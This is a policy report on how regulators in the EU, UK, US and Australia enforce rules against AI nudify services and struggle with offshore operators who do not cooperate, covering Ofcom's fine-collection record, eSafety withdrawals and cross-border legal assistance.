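# Enforcing AI misuse rules on platforms that refuse to cooperate

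## AI abuse services, the rules against them and the ways platforms refuse

An AI abuse service is a website, app or bot whose main use is harming people with artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known kind is the nudify service, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, usually without that person's consent. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia all have rules that apply to these services, and most of those rules took effect in 2026.

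Passing a rule does not ensure that platforms obey it. Many operators work from abroad, hide their identities or ignore regulators' letters. Some well-known platforms that carry the same abuse respond through lawyers and contest regulators' demands. Both are uncooperative platforms, meaning services that ignore, contest or evade a government's lawful order, whatever their reason.

The biggest nudify websites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for the publication Indicator. The figures come from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb and don't measure the number of victims.

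### What a nudify service depends on

The visitor uploads a photo and gets back an image or a video. Many sites let the visitor pick from a menu of sex acts and poses. These services depend on other companies, called intermediaries, and a government can put pressure on each of them.

A government can fine or prosecute the operator of an AI abuse service, or order them to stop, if it can find them. The operator needs a model, the trained software that makes the picture, but doesn't have to build one. Mantzarlis found at least two sites sending photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files and run them without Alibaba's involvement. Legislators can impose duties on a model's maker before release, but copies already on other people's machines are much harder to regulate.

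The site also needs a host, which rents out the computers it runs on, and a domain name, the address people type. A host can switch a customer off, and the companies that sell and register domain names can suspend one. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives hosts a reason to act. A host that stores a nudify tool for a customer is safe from prosecution if it did not know what it was storing and removed the tool promptly once it found out. After a notice from the police or a regulator, the host can no longer rely on not knowing and must remove the tool promptly to stay protected.

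Customers may find the site through advertising, a search engine or an app store, log in with an account from a large technology company, and pay by card. Any of these companies can stop serving the site. In Australia, the online safety regulator can send search engines delisting notices. In the UK, the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to drop a platform, or internet providers to block it, as Digital Watch's *UK's Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks* describes. These orders are called business disruption measures.

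The internet provider, which carries traffic to the user, can block access to a service when a government or court orders it to, whether or not the service consents. This access blocking differs from a geoblock, in which the service itself turns away visitors who appear to come from a given country. Finally, prosecutors can charge the user directly if the police can identify them.

Nudify sites still depend on ordinary suppliers. Mantzarlis found them relying on Google and on Cloudflare, a firm that speeds up and protects websites, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one site. This gives regulators some leverage, but an operator who loses one host can rent another, and a new domain name costs little. The main app stores and big card networks have far fewer substitutes, so regulators have more to gain from getting those companies to cut off a site.

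### What the rules forbid

Laws can ban the tool, the making of abusive images, their publication, or children's access to the site. Older EU law dealt mainly with the spread of such images on platforms, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch noted when they backed a ban on the tools. The EU introduced that ban in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, its general law on AI. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) concerns publication. Britain has the *Online Safety Act 2023* and a newer criminal offence. Australia relies on industry codes under its own Online Safety Act, whose terms the regulator, eSafety (2026), sets out in an enforcement notice.

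| Law | Who must obey | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, Article 5, from 2 December 2026 | Companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and those that use them | No systems for making realistic intimate images of real people without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material; safeguards in other systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for small firms, whichever is lower |
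| U.S. Congress: Take It Down Act, platform duties from 19 May 2026 | Public platforms for user content, or whose regular business includes such images | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, with known identical copies | $53,088 per violation |
| UK: *Online Safety Act 2023* | User-to-user, search and pornography services with UK links | For pornography, including nudify sites: highly effective age checks | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
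| UK: *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, tool offence from 29 June 2026 | Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a nudify tool | Do none of these things | Three years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Australia: codes that eSafety enforces, from March 2026 | Providers with Australian users, wherever they are | Keep children away from sexually explicit material | A$49.5 million |

The European ban covers more than nudify services. Providers may not market a system intended to make this material. They also may not market a general tool that foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, unless the tool has reasonable safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or edits that expose no more of the person's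 body.

The ban applies to a deployer, the AI Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority, only if they use it in order to make the forbidden material. The definition also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate could be liable only under national criminal law, if at all.

Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of two ceilings on EU fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, an unofficial copy of the penalty rules as amended. Legislators wrote this rule to spare start-ups, but it also benefits small nudify companies. One with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000. Britain applies the higher of its two ceilings, so in principle the same company could owe £18 million there.

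The U.S. Congress text makes it a crime to knowingly publish a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person, but American federal law does not restrict the tool used to make the image. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must show, among other things, harm or an intent to harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an adult victim and three for a minor. Platforms have the separate 48-hour removal duty.

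The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, nonetheless applied the removal duty to nudify services almost at once. The FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer such tools because they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. In the template letter of 20 May, the FTC (2026) quotes both definitions of a covered platform, the forum for user content and the business that regularly carries nonconsensual images, without settling which one a nudify site meets. The FTC's argument is reasonable but may not achieve much, because a removal request has to identify the image and help the platform locate it. A victim can't provide those details if the site gives the image only to the customer who ordered it.

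In Britain, Ofcom used the *Online Safety Act 2023* against a nudify provider, Itai Tech, for failing to keep children out with age checks. A newer offence covers making or supplying the tool itself. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explains that ministers understood the test to be whether a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied to generate nudified images. An accused person has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Managers who consent to or connive in a company's offence also commit it.

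The UK government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported in April that AI chatbots were set to come under the illegal content rules.

Age checks in Britain and Australia protect children who might visit a nudify site, but not the women whose photos are uploaded to it. A service could comply fully with the Australian codes and still make fake nude images of adults for other adults. This is presumably one reason the Australian government announced in September 2025 that it would legislate a ban on the services themselves.

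### Making a rule for foreigners, judging them and enforcing against them

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. A state may make a rule that applies to people abroad (prescriptive jurisdiction). Its courts or regulators may decide whether a particular foreigner broke the rule (adjudicative jurisdiction). Its officials may make that foreigner comply by taking money, seizing equipment or arresting someone (enforcement jurisdiction).

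Writing rules that cover foreign services is easier than enforcing them. Under section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a user-to-user or search service has "links with the United Kingdom", wherever the company is based, if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. It also has them if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The AI Act likewise applies to providers outside the EU who put systems on the EU market. Criminal law usually has a narrower reach. The nudify tool offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends to acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies. It does not extend in that way to an Argentine in Buenos Aires, though a prosecutor might argue that supplying an English customer is an act done in England.

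A regulator can rule against a company even when the company does not respond. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) opened on 9 May 2025. That November, Ofcom (2025) announced a £50,000 fine because the company's "nudify" site lacked age checks. According to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*, Ofcom added £5,000 because the company had not answered its requests for information.

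Ofcom's penalties are harder to enforce against companies abroad. Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom recover a penalty through the courts of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Those courts can reach money in a London bank account, but they cannot send bailiffs to an office in another country without that country's help, and courts are generally reluctant to collect another state's fines. A company with no money, staff or property in Britain can therefore owe Ofcom a large penalty without paying any of it.

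Because the operator may be out of reach, much of the enforcement effort goes into intermediaries. Internet providers are by definition in the country enforcing the rules, and payment firms, search engines and app stores usually have a business there that they want to keep.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the AI assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, which gives it access to X's audience. It is a general-purpose tool, so it is not an AI abuse service in the sense above. But by early January 2026 people were using it as they use nudify sites, to edit photos of real people into sexualised images.

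Officials reacted within days, according to a timeline by the law firm Baker Botts. On 9 January the US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Their press release characterised Grok as "generating illegal sexual images at scale". On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had become the first countries to block Grok. The concern covered images of minors as well as adults.

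In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of another person without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until early 2026. A note by the law firm Wiggin, *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the timing to the Grok controversy.

The EU's rule on general tools without reasonable safeguards would have covered Grok, which a ban limited to dedicated nudify apps would have missed. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms such as X, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. A nudify site running on somebody else's model would normally fall to a national authority, which is likely to have a smaller budget and a defendant who is harder to find.

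### Five situations that call for different tools

Refusal takes several forms, and a tool that works on one may be useless on another.

The government has nobody to talk to when an operator is hidden and offshore. In 2026 eSafety approached a nudify service that was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The provider, based in Argentina, did not respond, and eSafety issued a formal direction giving it 14 days to protect children. eSafety at least knew which country the provider was in. For some operators, an agency may have only an email address, which the FTC template gives as an example of "contact information".

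Other companies are easy to find and break no law where they are based. The clearest example is the message board 4chan, which is not an AI service. Ofcom fined the American company behind it, and the company sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that the US Constitution protects it. Nudify tools could lead to the same conflict. An American firm that sold one and ran a proper removal process might comply with the federal Take It Down Act while breaching the EU ban, although it could still violate state law. Baker Botts notes that Texas, for instance, prohibits AI systems developed with intent to create explicit deepfakes of minors.

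A large platform that contests the order, such as X, is nearly the opposite of the hidden operator. X has users, income and staff in many of the countries that regulate it, so it cannot disappear, but it can afford to fight, as it did when it publicly refused demands from French criminal investigators. Its presence gives a government many ways to put pressure on it, but the government also risks more, because any measure against the whole platform affects millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

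Some platforms cannot read their users' messages. The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. By design, Signal cannot find and delete a fake nude in a private chat, even if ordered to. The U.S. Congress text exempts email and broadband providers from the removal duty but has no specific exemption for encrypted messengers, so the question of what they owe a victim remains difficult to answer.

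Finally, some software has no operator. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model such as Qwen and runs it at home, there is no site to block or account to close. The AI Act partly excludes open-source systems, but *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the exclusion does not cover prohibited practices. The Act therefore still applies to whoever released the model, at least for foreseeable misuse that does not require significant modification.

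The law can also target people who possess an AI abuse tool. Britain has legislated for this in one area. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, on *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, covers possession as well as supply, with a maximum of five years in prison according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The official text still marked the section as not yet in force in July 2026. The offence of supplying an ordinary nudify tool does not cover possession.

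### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A regulator may announce success when quite different things have happened.

At a minimum, cooperation means that the platform replies, pays or makes the change that the law requires. Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites, £600,000, and the company has since introduced age checks on the sites Ofcom investigated. This case involves pornography rather than AI, and the company has a business worth keeping lawful.

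A platform may instead withdraw from one country. Itai Tech's nudify site was not accessible from a UK internet address when BBC News reported the company's fine. Withdrawal protects local users more reliably than local victims. People in Britain lost easy access to the site, but someone in Spain can upload a photo of a British woman as easily as before.

Stopping the conduct everywhere means closing the service or removing the function for all customers. Most of the rules above do not strictly require this. The EU prohibits putting such a system on the EU market, so a provider can comply by leaving that market. Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began to apply.

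Governments presumably want abuse to fall, so that fewer people have fake sexual images made of them. A fall in abuse is by far the hardest of the four to show. Traffic to one site can drop to nothing while its customers go elsewhere or its operator opens under a new name. This movement from a service that has stopped to one that has not is called displacement. Measuring it requires figures for the whole market, not just one site. Victims' reports help, but many victims never learn that an image exists.

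One Australian case passed through more than one of these outcomes. Three widely used nudify services, which people had used to make child sexual exploitation material in schools, withdrew from the country after eSafety took action in late 2025. They later relaunched under a new owner with mandatory age checks, which probably make them harder for children to use. eSafety gives no count of the images made before and after, so the case does not show whether fewer people are being abused.

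## Orders and fines sent to services abroad

A regulator that wants a nudify service to change usually starts by writing to it. A letter is cheap to send and requires only an address, and some operators comply after receiving one. If the operator refuses, the regulator can issue a formal order, impose a fine and try to collect the money. Most British attempts to fine foreign services have stalled at the collection stage.

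Ofcom has published a detailed record of its attempts to enforce its rules on services abroad. Most of the companies it has fined run ordinary pornography sites, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what nudify operators will do. Australia's eSafety has fewer cases, but they concern nudify services.

### From a letter to a debt

Ofcom's case against Itai Tech, the company behind a nudify site, went through almost every stage of the British procedure. Early in 2025, Ofcom asked pornography services how and when they would introduce age checks, and whom to contact about them. Ofcom reported that many services replied with plans covering around 1,300 sites. A small number blocked British visitors instead, and others neither replied nor added checks.

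On 9 May 2025 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into Itai Tech. Shortly afterwards the company geoblocked the UK. On 24 June Ofcom sent it an information notice, a legally binding demand for facts. Regulators need these notices because they often can't tell from outside how a service works. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, gave Grok's nudification as an example: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know".

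Itai Tech did not answer in time, which is itself a breach, so Ofcom widened its investigation to include the failure. On 17 September it issued a provisional notice of contravention, a draft decision that sets out the facts, the breaches and the action Ofcom proposes. The company had 20 working days to argue against it. Itai Tech sent the missing information only after this notice. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Youngtek Solutions Ltd’s compliance*, Youngtek Solutions, the pornography company that later added age checks, also answered only after a provisional decision. Ofcom fined it £100,000 for the delay. These are only two cases, but they suggest that companies are more likely to respond to a draft fine than to a request for information.

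Ofcom issued its final ruling, called a confirmation decision, on 20 November 2025, imposing the fines of £50,000 and £5,000. In setting the larger fine, Ofcom took into account how early Itai Tech had blocked British visitors. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026, eight months after opening it.

Other cases take longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply* (2025) concerned a company with two pornography sites. Ofcom opened the case in June 2025, sent an information notice in December, reached a provisional finding the following March and imposed an £80,000 fine on 18 June 2026. A service that ignored Ofcom could have kept earning money from British visitors throughout that year.

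A final decision can also order the company to make changes and set a penalty for each day it doesn't. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined the pornography company 8579 LLC £1.35 million for having no age checks, and £50,000 for ignoring an information request. The company had to introduce checks immediately or pay another £1,000 a day. AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, had 72 hours to comply before the same daily penalty began, as Luck reported for the broadcaster LBC. AVS had already introduced what it called age verification, but Ofcom did not consider it effective enough.

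The law gives a company at least 28 days to pay. After that, Ofcom has to collect the fine as a debt, as it explains in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). If the company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and have bailiffs seize and sell them.

If the company has no assets in the UK, Ofcom must find out who is behind it and what they own. This often requires help from foreign police forces and private investigators. Ofcom must then deliver the court papers to a person and find a foreign court willing to recognise a British judgment. Any of these steps can fail. According to Ofcom, some operators have set up their companies to make enforcement difficult, for instance by registering in places that demand little information about owners.

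### Why some operators ignore fines and others react

An operator with no assets in Britain that Ofcom could seize can ignore its letters, since Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site merely because a fine is unpaid. 4chan's lawyer told the BBC that the company had no intention of paying.

A service that obeys can also lose customers. Pornhub, the world's most visited pornography site, told BBC News that its UK visitors had fallen by 77% since it introduced age checks. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of those people gave up pornography and how many moved to sites without checks, though some probably moved. When Ofcom opened investigations into 20 more pornography sites in November 2025, it chose them partly because some had gained a lot of traffic since the age-check rules began. An operator who ignores the rules may therefore gain customers from competitors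 who follow them. Nudify customers have at least as much reason to avoid identifying themselves, so a nudify service that introduced age checks might lose a similar share.

A geoblock is cheaper than complying. The operator loses its British income but keeps the rest of its business unchanged, and it doesn't have to build or buy an age-check system. Ofcom accepts geoblocking as a way to protect UK users. Itai Tech blocked the UK within weeks but took until the autumn to answer questions about itself, which makes sense if blocking one country cost it little and it saw disclosure as risky.

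Several services outside the AI field have reacted in the same way before Ofcom fined them. Four file-sharing services blocked British users in 2025, and Ofcom closed cases as a result, according to MLex's *Ofcom fines 4chan under Online Safety Act* (2025). In *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026), Ofcom credited its taskforce on small but risky services with changes at nine more sites, which mainly hosted graphic violence or suicide content. Seven of them blocked the UK and two added age checks, all without a formal investigation. Ofcom did not say how many sites the taskforce had approached without success, so its success rate is unknown.

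Itai Tech had another reason to react, because it was on the UK register of companies and, BBC News found, had recently applied to be struck off. A creditor can object to a striking-off, so a British registration gives Ofcom some leverage even when the people behind the company are elsewhere. Itai Tech's payment therefore doesn't show that wholly offshore nudify operators pay fines.

### What Ofcom has collected

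On 6 October 2026, Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety group, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in all (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. According to the case records, they were Itai Tech, which paid £55,000, and First Time Videos, which paid £80,000.

That is about 1.9% of the value of the fines. The share was much the same earlier in the programme, when LBC understood that Ofcom had received £55,000, all from Itai Tech, out of roughly £3 million. The unpaid total has probably grown since October. Ferguson (2026), in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*, reported the new penalties on 30 November, which bring the value of all fines to more than £7.8 million.

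If an operator treated 1.9% as its chance of having to pay, a £1 million fine would cost it about £19,000 in expectation:

£1,000,000 × 0.019 = £19,000

A service that made £5,000 a month from British customers would earn that back in four months. Daily penalties of £1,000 hardly change the result, because they add £365,000 over a year but only about £7,000 after the same discount. Even a fine of £18 million, the most Ofcom can impose on a small company, would have an expected cost of around £340,000.

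This calculation shows how weak a fine is when almost nobody pays, but 1.9% is a poor estimate of the risk to any particular company because few companies are near the average. A company with £1 million in a London bank account should expect to lose nearly all of it, while an anonymous operator with no assets in Britain, in a country whose courts won't recognise a British judgment, should expect to lose nothing.

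The fined companies are also unusual. Griffiths said Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services that posed specific risks, the vast majority of them overseas. In reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom counted nine fined companies that were outside the UK or did not state where they were. Their penalties between April 2025 and June 2026 came to £6.1 million, most of the total. Ofcom refused to say how much of this it had received, because the law restricts what it can disclose about particular businesses. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily, and they are more likely to have British assets from which the money could be recovered if they don't. The expectation is plausible, but the October figures include no payment from a large company that could confirm it.

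Some of the debts were new, as Ofcom had imposed £1.36 million of the fines, nearly a fifth of the total, in the three months before the letter. One of these, for £730,000, was imposed on 4 September, so the minimum period for payment had ended only a few days before the letter. Ofcom has started trying to recover every overdue fine, and the share it collects may rise as foreign proceedings finish.

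The share of companies that had paid, two of 11, was somewhat higher than the share of the money that had been paid. Those two owed less than £100,000 each, while the other nine owed more than £760,000 each on average. A small fine may be easier to pay than to fight, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 4chan and a file-sharing site had each refused or failed to pay £20,000 when LBC made its count.

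### Compliance without payment

Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, has argued that collecting fines is not the only measure of success, and told LBC that the threat of sanctions was itself an effective deterrent. Regulators owed large sums in fines have an obvious reason to say this, but the evidence partly supports her.

On 20 October 2026 Dawes told a House of Commons committee that nine fines remained unpaid, four sites had geoblocked the UK, and three were still running unchanged, according to the political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). The website reported 11 fines, but Griffiths's letter shows that 11 was the number of providers. It is unclear whether the four geoblocked sites include those of Itai Tech and First Time Videos, which both paid and blocked the UK.

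Even so, nine providers had not paid, but only three services had not changed. Individual cases show how these numbers can differ. In July, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of one pornography site £630,000 after the site had already blocked British visitors. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £730,000 as its site introduced age checks.

| Provider | Service | Fines | Change for UK visitors | Paid by 6 October 2026 |
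|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | Nudify site | £55,000 | Geoblock | Yes |
| First Time Videos | Two pornography sites | £80,000 | Geoblock, with age checks promised | Yes |
| Provider fined in July 2026 | Pornography site | £630,000 | Geoblock | No |
| Provider fined in September 2026 | Pornography site | £730,000 | Age checks | No |

All four services in the table did something to keep British children out. For a rule about children's access, that matters more than whether the Treasury collects the fines. But the fines may have had little to do with it. Itai Tech and the provider fined in July blocked the UK while Ofcom was still investigating, before it had fined them. The investigation, and perhaps fear of what might follow, seems to have been the main reason they acted.

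An operator can also lift a geoblock as easily as it put one up. Griffiths raised this problem with the Lords committee, and Ofcom says it will keep monitoring the sites. However, Ofcom has less leverage the second time if the operator has learned that not paying a fine has no consequences.

### Withdrawals from Australia

eSafety has got several nudify services to leave Australia without first having to collect a fine. In September 2025 it sent a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran three of the world's most widely used nudify services. Together they received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety accused the company of failing to stop customers from making child sexual exploitation material, and found that it had even marketed features for undressing "any girl" and for generating "schoolgirl" images. The company withdrew all three services from Australia in November.

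Ofcom fined Itai Tech over children visiting the site, whereas eSafety's warning was about the images that customers could make there. To comply with a rule against making abuse material, an operator has to control what its tool produces, which is harder for a business that sells fake nudes than checking its customers' ages. Leaving the country may have been the easiest option.

In 2026 eSafety switched to using the new Australian codes on children's access. Under what it calls a graduated approach, it contacts the provider, then issues a direction to comply, and may later seek a civil penalty in court or tell search engines to delist the site. The service in Argentina that ignored its first contact received such a direction in May. By 26 June three more services had withdrawn after eSafety required age checks, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia,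 watchdog says* (2026). By then, seven of the most-used nudify services in Australia were either offline or complying with the age-check rules.

This is a much better result than Ofcom's payment record would suggest. One explanation is that Australia is a small market for these companies. The British company's 100,000 Australian visits a month would be about 0.3% of the worldwide traffic of the ten biggest nudify sites in October 2026. That percentage is rough because the figures cover different sites and dates, but few operators would risk a legal fight for so little business. A regulator in a larger market might meet more resistance.

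#### Where the visitors went

In the May direction, eSafety reported that Australian traffic to the Argentine service had increased sharply over the previous six months, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month by March 2026. That period began at about the time the three British-run services withdrew, so some of their customers probably moved to the Argentine service.

Even if displaced customers made all 40,000 visits to the Argentine service, those visits would have replaced only 40% of the 100,000 monthly visits that the British company gave up. The actual share must be lower, because the service already had some Australian visitors. But the rest of the visits did not necessarily stop. People could have gone to several other services, including some too small or too new for eSafety to mention, and the three services themselves came back at some point before May.

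The increase might also have other causes. Nudify tools were in the news throughout January because of Grok, and the Argentine service may have advertised more or cut its prices. To separate these explanations, eSafety would need monthly counts of Australian visits to every sizeable nudify service, including new ones, from before September 2025 until well after June 2026. If total visits fell while the Argentine service grew, the withdrawals reduced use despite some displacement. Australia mainly changed which companies served its residents if the total stayed level. The published figures for individual services are compatible with either outcome.

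Repeated action could still help. Each time a popular service leaves, users have to find another one, and a new operator has to build an audience. Some users, especially teenagers acting on impulse, may not bother. When the three services withdrew, eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, predicted a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren victimised. That seems reasonable for the weeks after a withdrawal, but less so the longer a substitute is available.

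### An Italian order and American letters

Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against Clothoff, a nudify app run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. It ordered an immediate suspension and barred the company from processing Italian users' personal data, according to Digital Watch's *Italy bans deepfake app that undresses people*. The authority objected that Clothoff did not check that the people in the photos had consented, did not label the images as artificial and let anyone use the app, including minors.

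A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so the authority could act under privacy law on behalf of the person in the picture without waiting for a special law on nudify tools. It could also act urgently, whereas Ofcom took more than six months to reach a final decision on Itai Tech. But a ban on processing Italian users' data, like a geoblock, may do little for Italians when customers abroad upload photos of them.

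The authority also opened a wider investigation into similar apps. An order against one company leaves its competitors free to serve the same customers, and most of the biggest nudify sites were still accessible from Italy in December 2026. Indicator, which checked the sites, withholds their names from the general public, so its free findings don't show whether Clothoff was among them.

In the United States, the FTC's letters to 12 nudify sites in May 2026 resembled Ofcom's opening correspondence more than an order. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency told the companies to "immediately come into compliance" with the Take It Down Act or face legal action. A week earlier, the agency had sent reminders to 15 large platforms, including Apple, Meta and X. It also opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that fail to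 process their requests.

After a warning, those complaints could lead the FTC to bring a case. A site that ignored 100 valid requests could in theory face penalties of more than $5 million. That is a serious threat to a company that is American or has money in the United States, but the FTC would have the same difficulties collecting from an anonymous company elsewhere that Ofcom has collecting its fines.

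The FTC did not name the 12 companies. It had a sensible reason to be discreet, as did eSafety, which keeps its targets anonymous to avoid advertising them. But this means outsiders can't check whether the sites added a way to request removal, blocked American visitors or did nothing. A regulator could address this by publishing the outcomes without the names, as eSafety did in June with its total of seven services.

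### The first day of the European ban

The EU's ban on nudify systems tested whether operators would leave a large market before anyone forced them to. When Mantzarlis and Shultz checked ten sites from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect, nine had stayed. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Leaving the EU would mean giving up much more business than leaving Australia, which may be one reason so few had left.

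The researchers also tested the sites with a photorealistic image of someone who did not exist, to avoid making a fake nude of a real person. None of the ten sites rejected the image because of its content. Eight started to undress the figure without asking for payment, and six produced a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up in which customers confirmed that they had consent.

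The test is good evidence about the checks sites make before the tool runs. The ban requires the explicit consent of the person shown, which an invented person can't give. If a site had asked the subject of the photo to confirm their identity, the researchers' image should have failed. Eight sites evidently started work on it without this check. A checkbox only records what the customer claims, and a customer who wants to abuse someone will tick it.

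The sites may not have broken the law by undressing this image, because the ban concerns identifiable people and the picture showed none. An operator could argue that its software detects artificial faces and applies stricter checks to real ones. Such checks seem unlikely given how the sites advertise themselves, but a test with an artificial image can't rule them out. Mantzarlis and Shultz therefore suggest that regulators will need either full access to how nudify services process photos or legal protection for tests that use real images donated for the purpose.

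The test on the first morning shows that the threat of fines had not persuaded most of the big operators to leave in advance. Some may not have heard of the ban, and others may have been waiting to see whether a regulator would write to them. The test can't show whether enforcement works, because authorities had not had time to enforce anything. The Australian cases suggest that a letter to a particular company can achieve more than a general rule. A single check of the tenth site can't establish whether its operator had withdrawn or its server was down.

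The October traffic is useful mainly as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the test after regulators send their first orders, using the same ten sites and any newly popular ones. If visits from the EU fell well below 6.3 million while those from the rest of the world held steady, the ban would be the likely cause. If the original ten lost their European visitors and ten new sites gained about as many, the orders would have shifted the trade to other sites without reducing it much.

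## Asking the operator's home state for help

When an operator ignores a regulator's letters and has no money within the regulator's reach, a government can turn to the operator's home state, the country where the operator lives or is based. That country's police can search premises and make arrests, and its courts can order local companies to hand over records. Governments routinely ask each other for evidence and often get it, though slowly. They seldom collect each other's fines, and they may refuse to help at all when a case involves free speech.

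### How mutual legal assistance works

The formal procedure is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to gather evidence or take legal steps on its territory. Suppose British detectives are investigating a nudify site that runs on a rented server in the United States. The hosting company knows who pays the bill and where the customer logs in from, but a British warrant has no force there.

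A British prosecutor writes a letter of request, setting out the facts, the suspected offence and the records needed. Under the treaty between Britain and the United States, the letter goes through each country's central authority, the office designated for these requests. Britain's is the Home Secretary. The American one is the Attorney General, for whom the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs handles the requests. Lawyers in that office check that the treaty covers the request and that an American judge would find the facts sufficient. A federal prosecutor then asks a local court for an order or a search warrant. The hosting company gives the records to the American authorities, who send them to Britain through the same two offices.

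Many treaties also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though not necessarily under the same name. Some treaties apply this test only to intrusive steps such as searches. The test could matter a good deal for nudify services, because Britain has made it a crime to supply the tool and American federal law has not. A request that described only the supply of the tool might fail, but one that described the publication of a fake nude of an identifiable woman would probably pass, since the Take It Down Act makes that a crime too.

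States can also refuse a request that passes this test. Treaties commonly allow refusal if the offence is political, if a court has already tried the person for the same conduct, or if helping would harm the state's sovereignty, security or other essential interests. "Essential interests" can cover almost any objection. Other requests stall because they are incomplete. To get the contents of an account, such as stored photos, from the United States, foreign police must show probable cause, meaning specific facts that make it likely the account holds evidence of a crime. Officers trained in other legal systems often leave those facts out, so the American lawyers send the request back.

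In 2013 a panel that advised President Obama on surveillance estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found in 2014 that members of its cybercrime treaty normally took six to 24 months. The delay may have shortened since then, although the European Commission still used the ten-month figure in 2018 when it argued for faster rules.

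A nudify site can change hosts in a day. A careful operator may also rent the server in one country, take payments in another and register the company in a third, so that investigators learn from each answer only where to send the next request. Three requests in a row would take two and a half years at ten months each. Police can ask a host to preserve its records in the meantime, but the site can keep making images.

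Even a successful request for mutual legal assistance usually produces only evidence. To take the site down, the home state must then act under its own law, such as by seizing the server or prosecuting the operator. Mutual legal assistance is also mainly for criminal cases, so a regulator that enforces age checks through civil fines generally can't use it.

### Faster routes to the data

Governments have tried to shorten the process by letting investigators deal directly with the company that holds the data, or by giving more countries a treaty to rely on. Investigators can use the routes in the table to obtain data, but not to remove a service.

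| Route | Status | What investigators can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applies from 18 August 2026 | Customer details, traffic records and content, directly from the provider, normally within ten days |
| Agreements under the US CLOUD Act | In force with the UK since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024 | Stored data and live communications, directly from American providers |
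| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Opened for signature in May 2022; needs five ratifications | Domain registration and customer details directly from companies; traffic records through a faster official channel |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Opened for signature in October 2025; needs 40 ratifications | Electronic evidence through mutual legal assistance, including between countries that have no other treaty |

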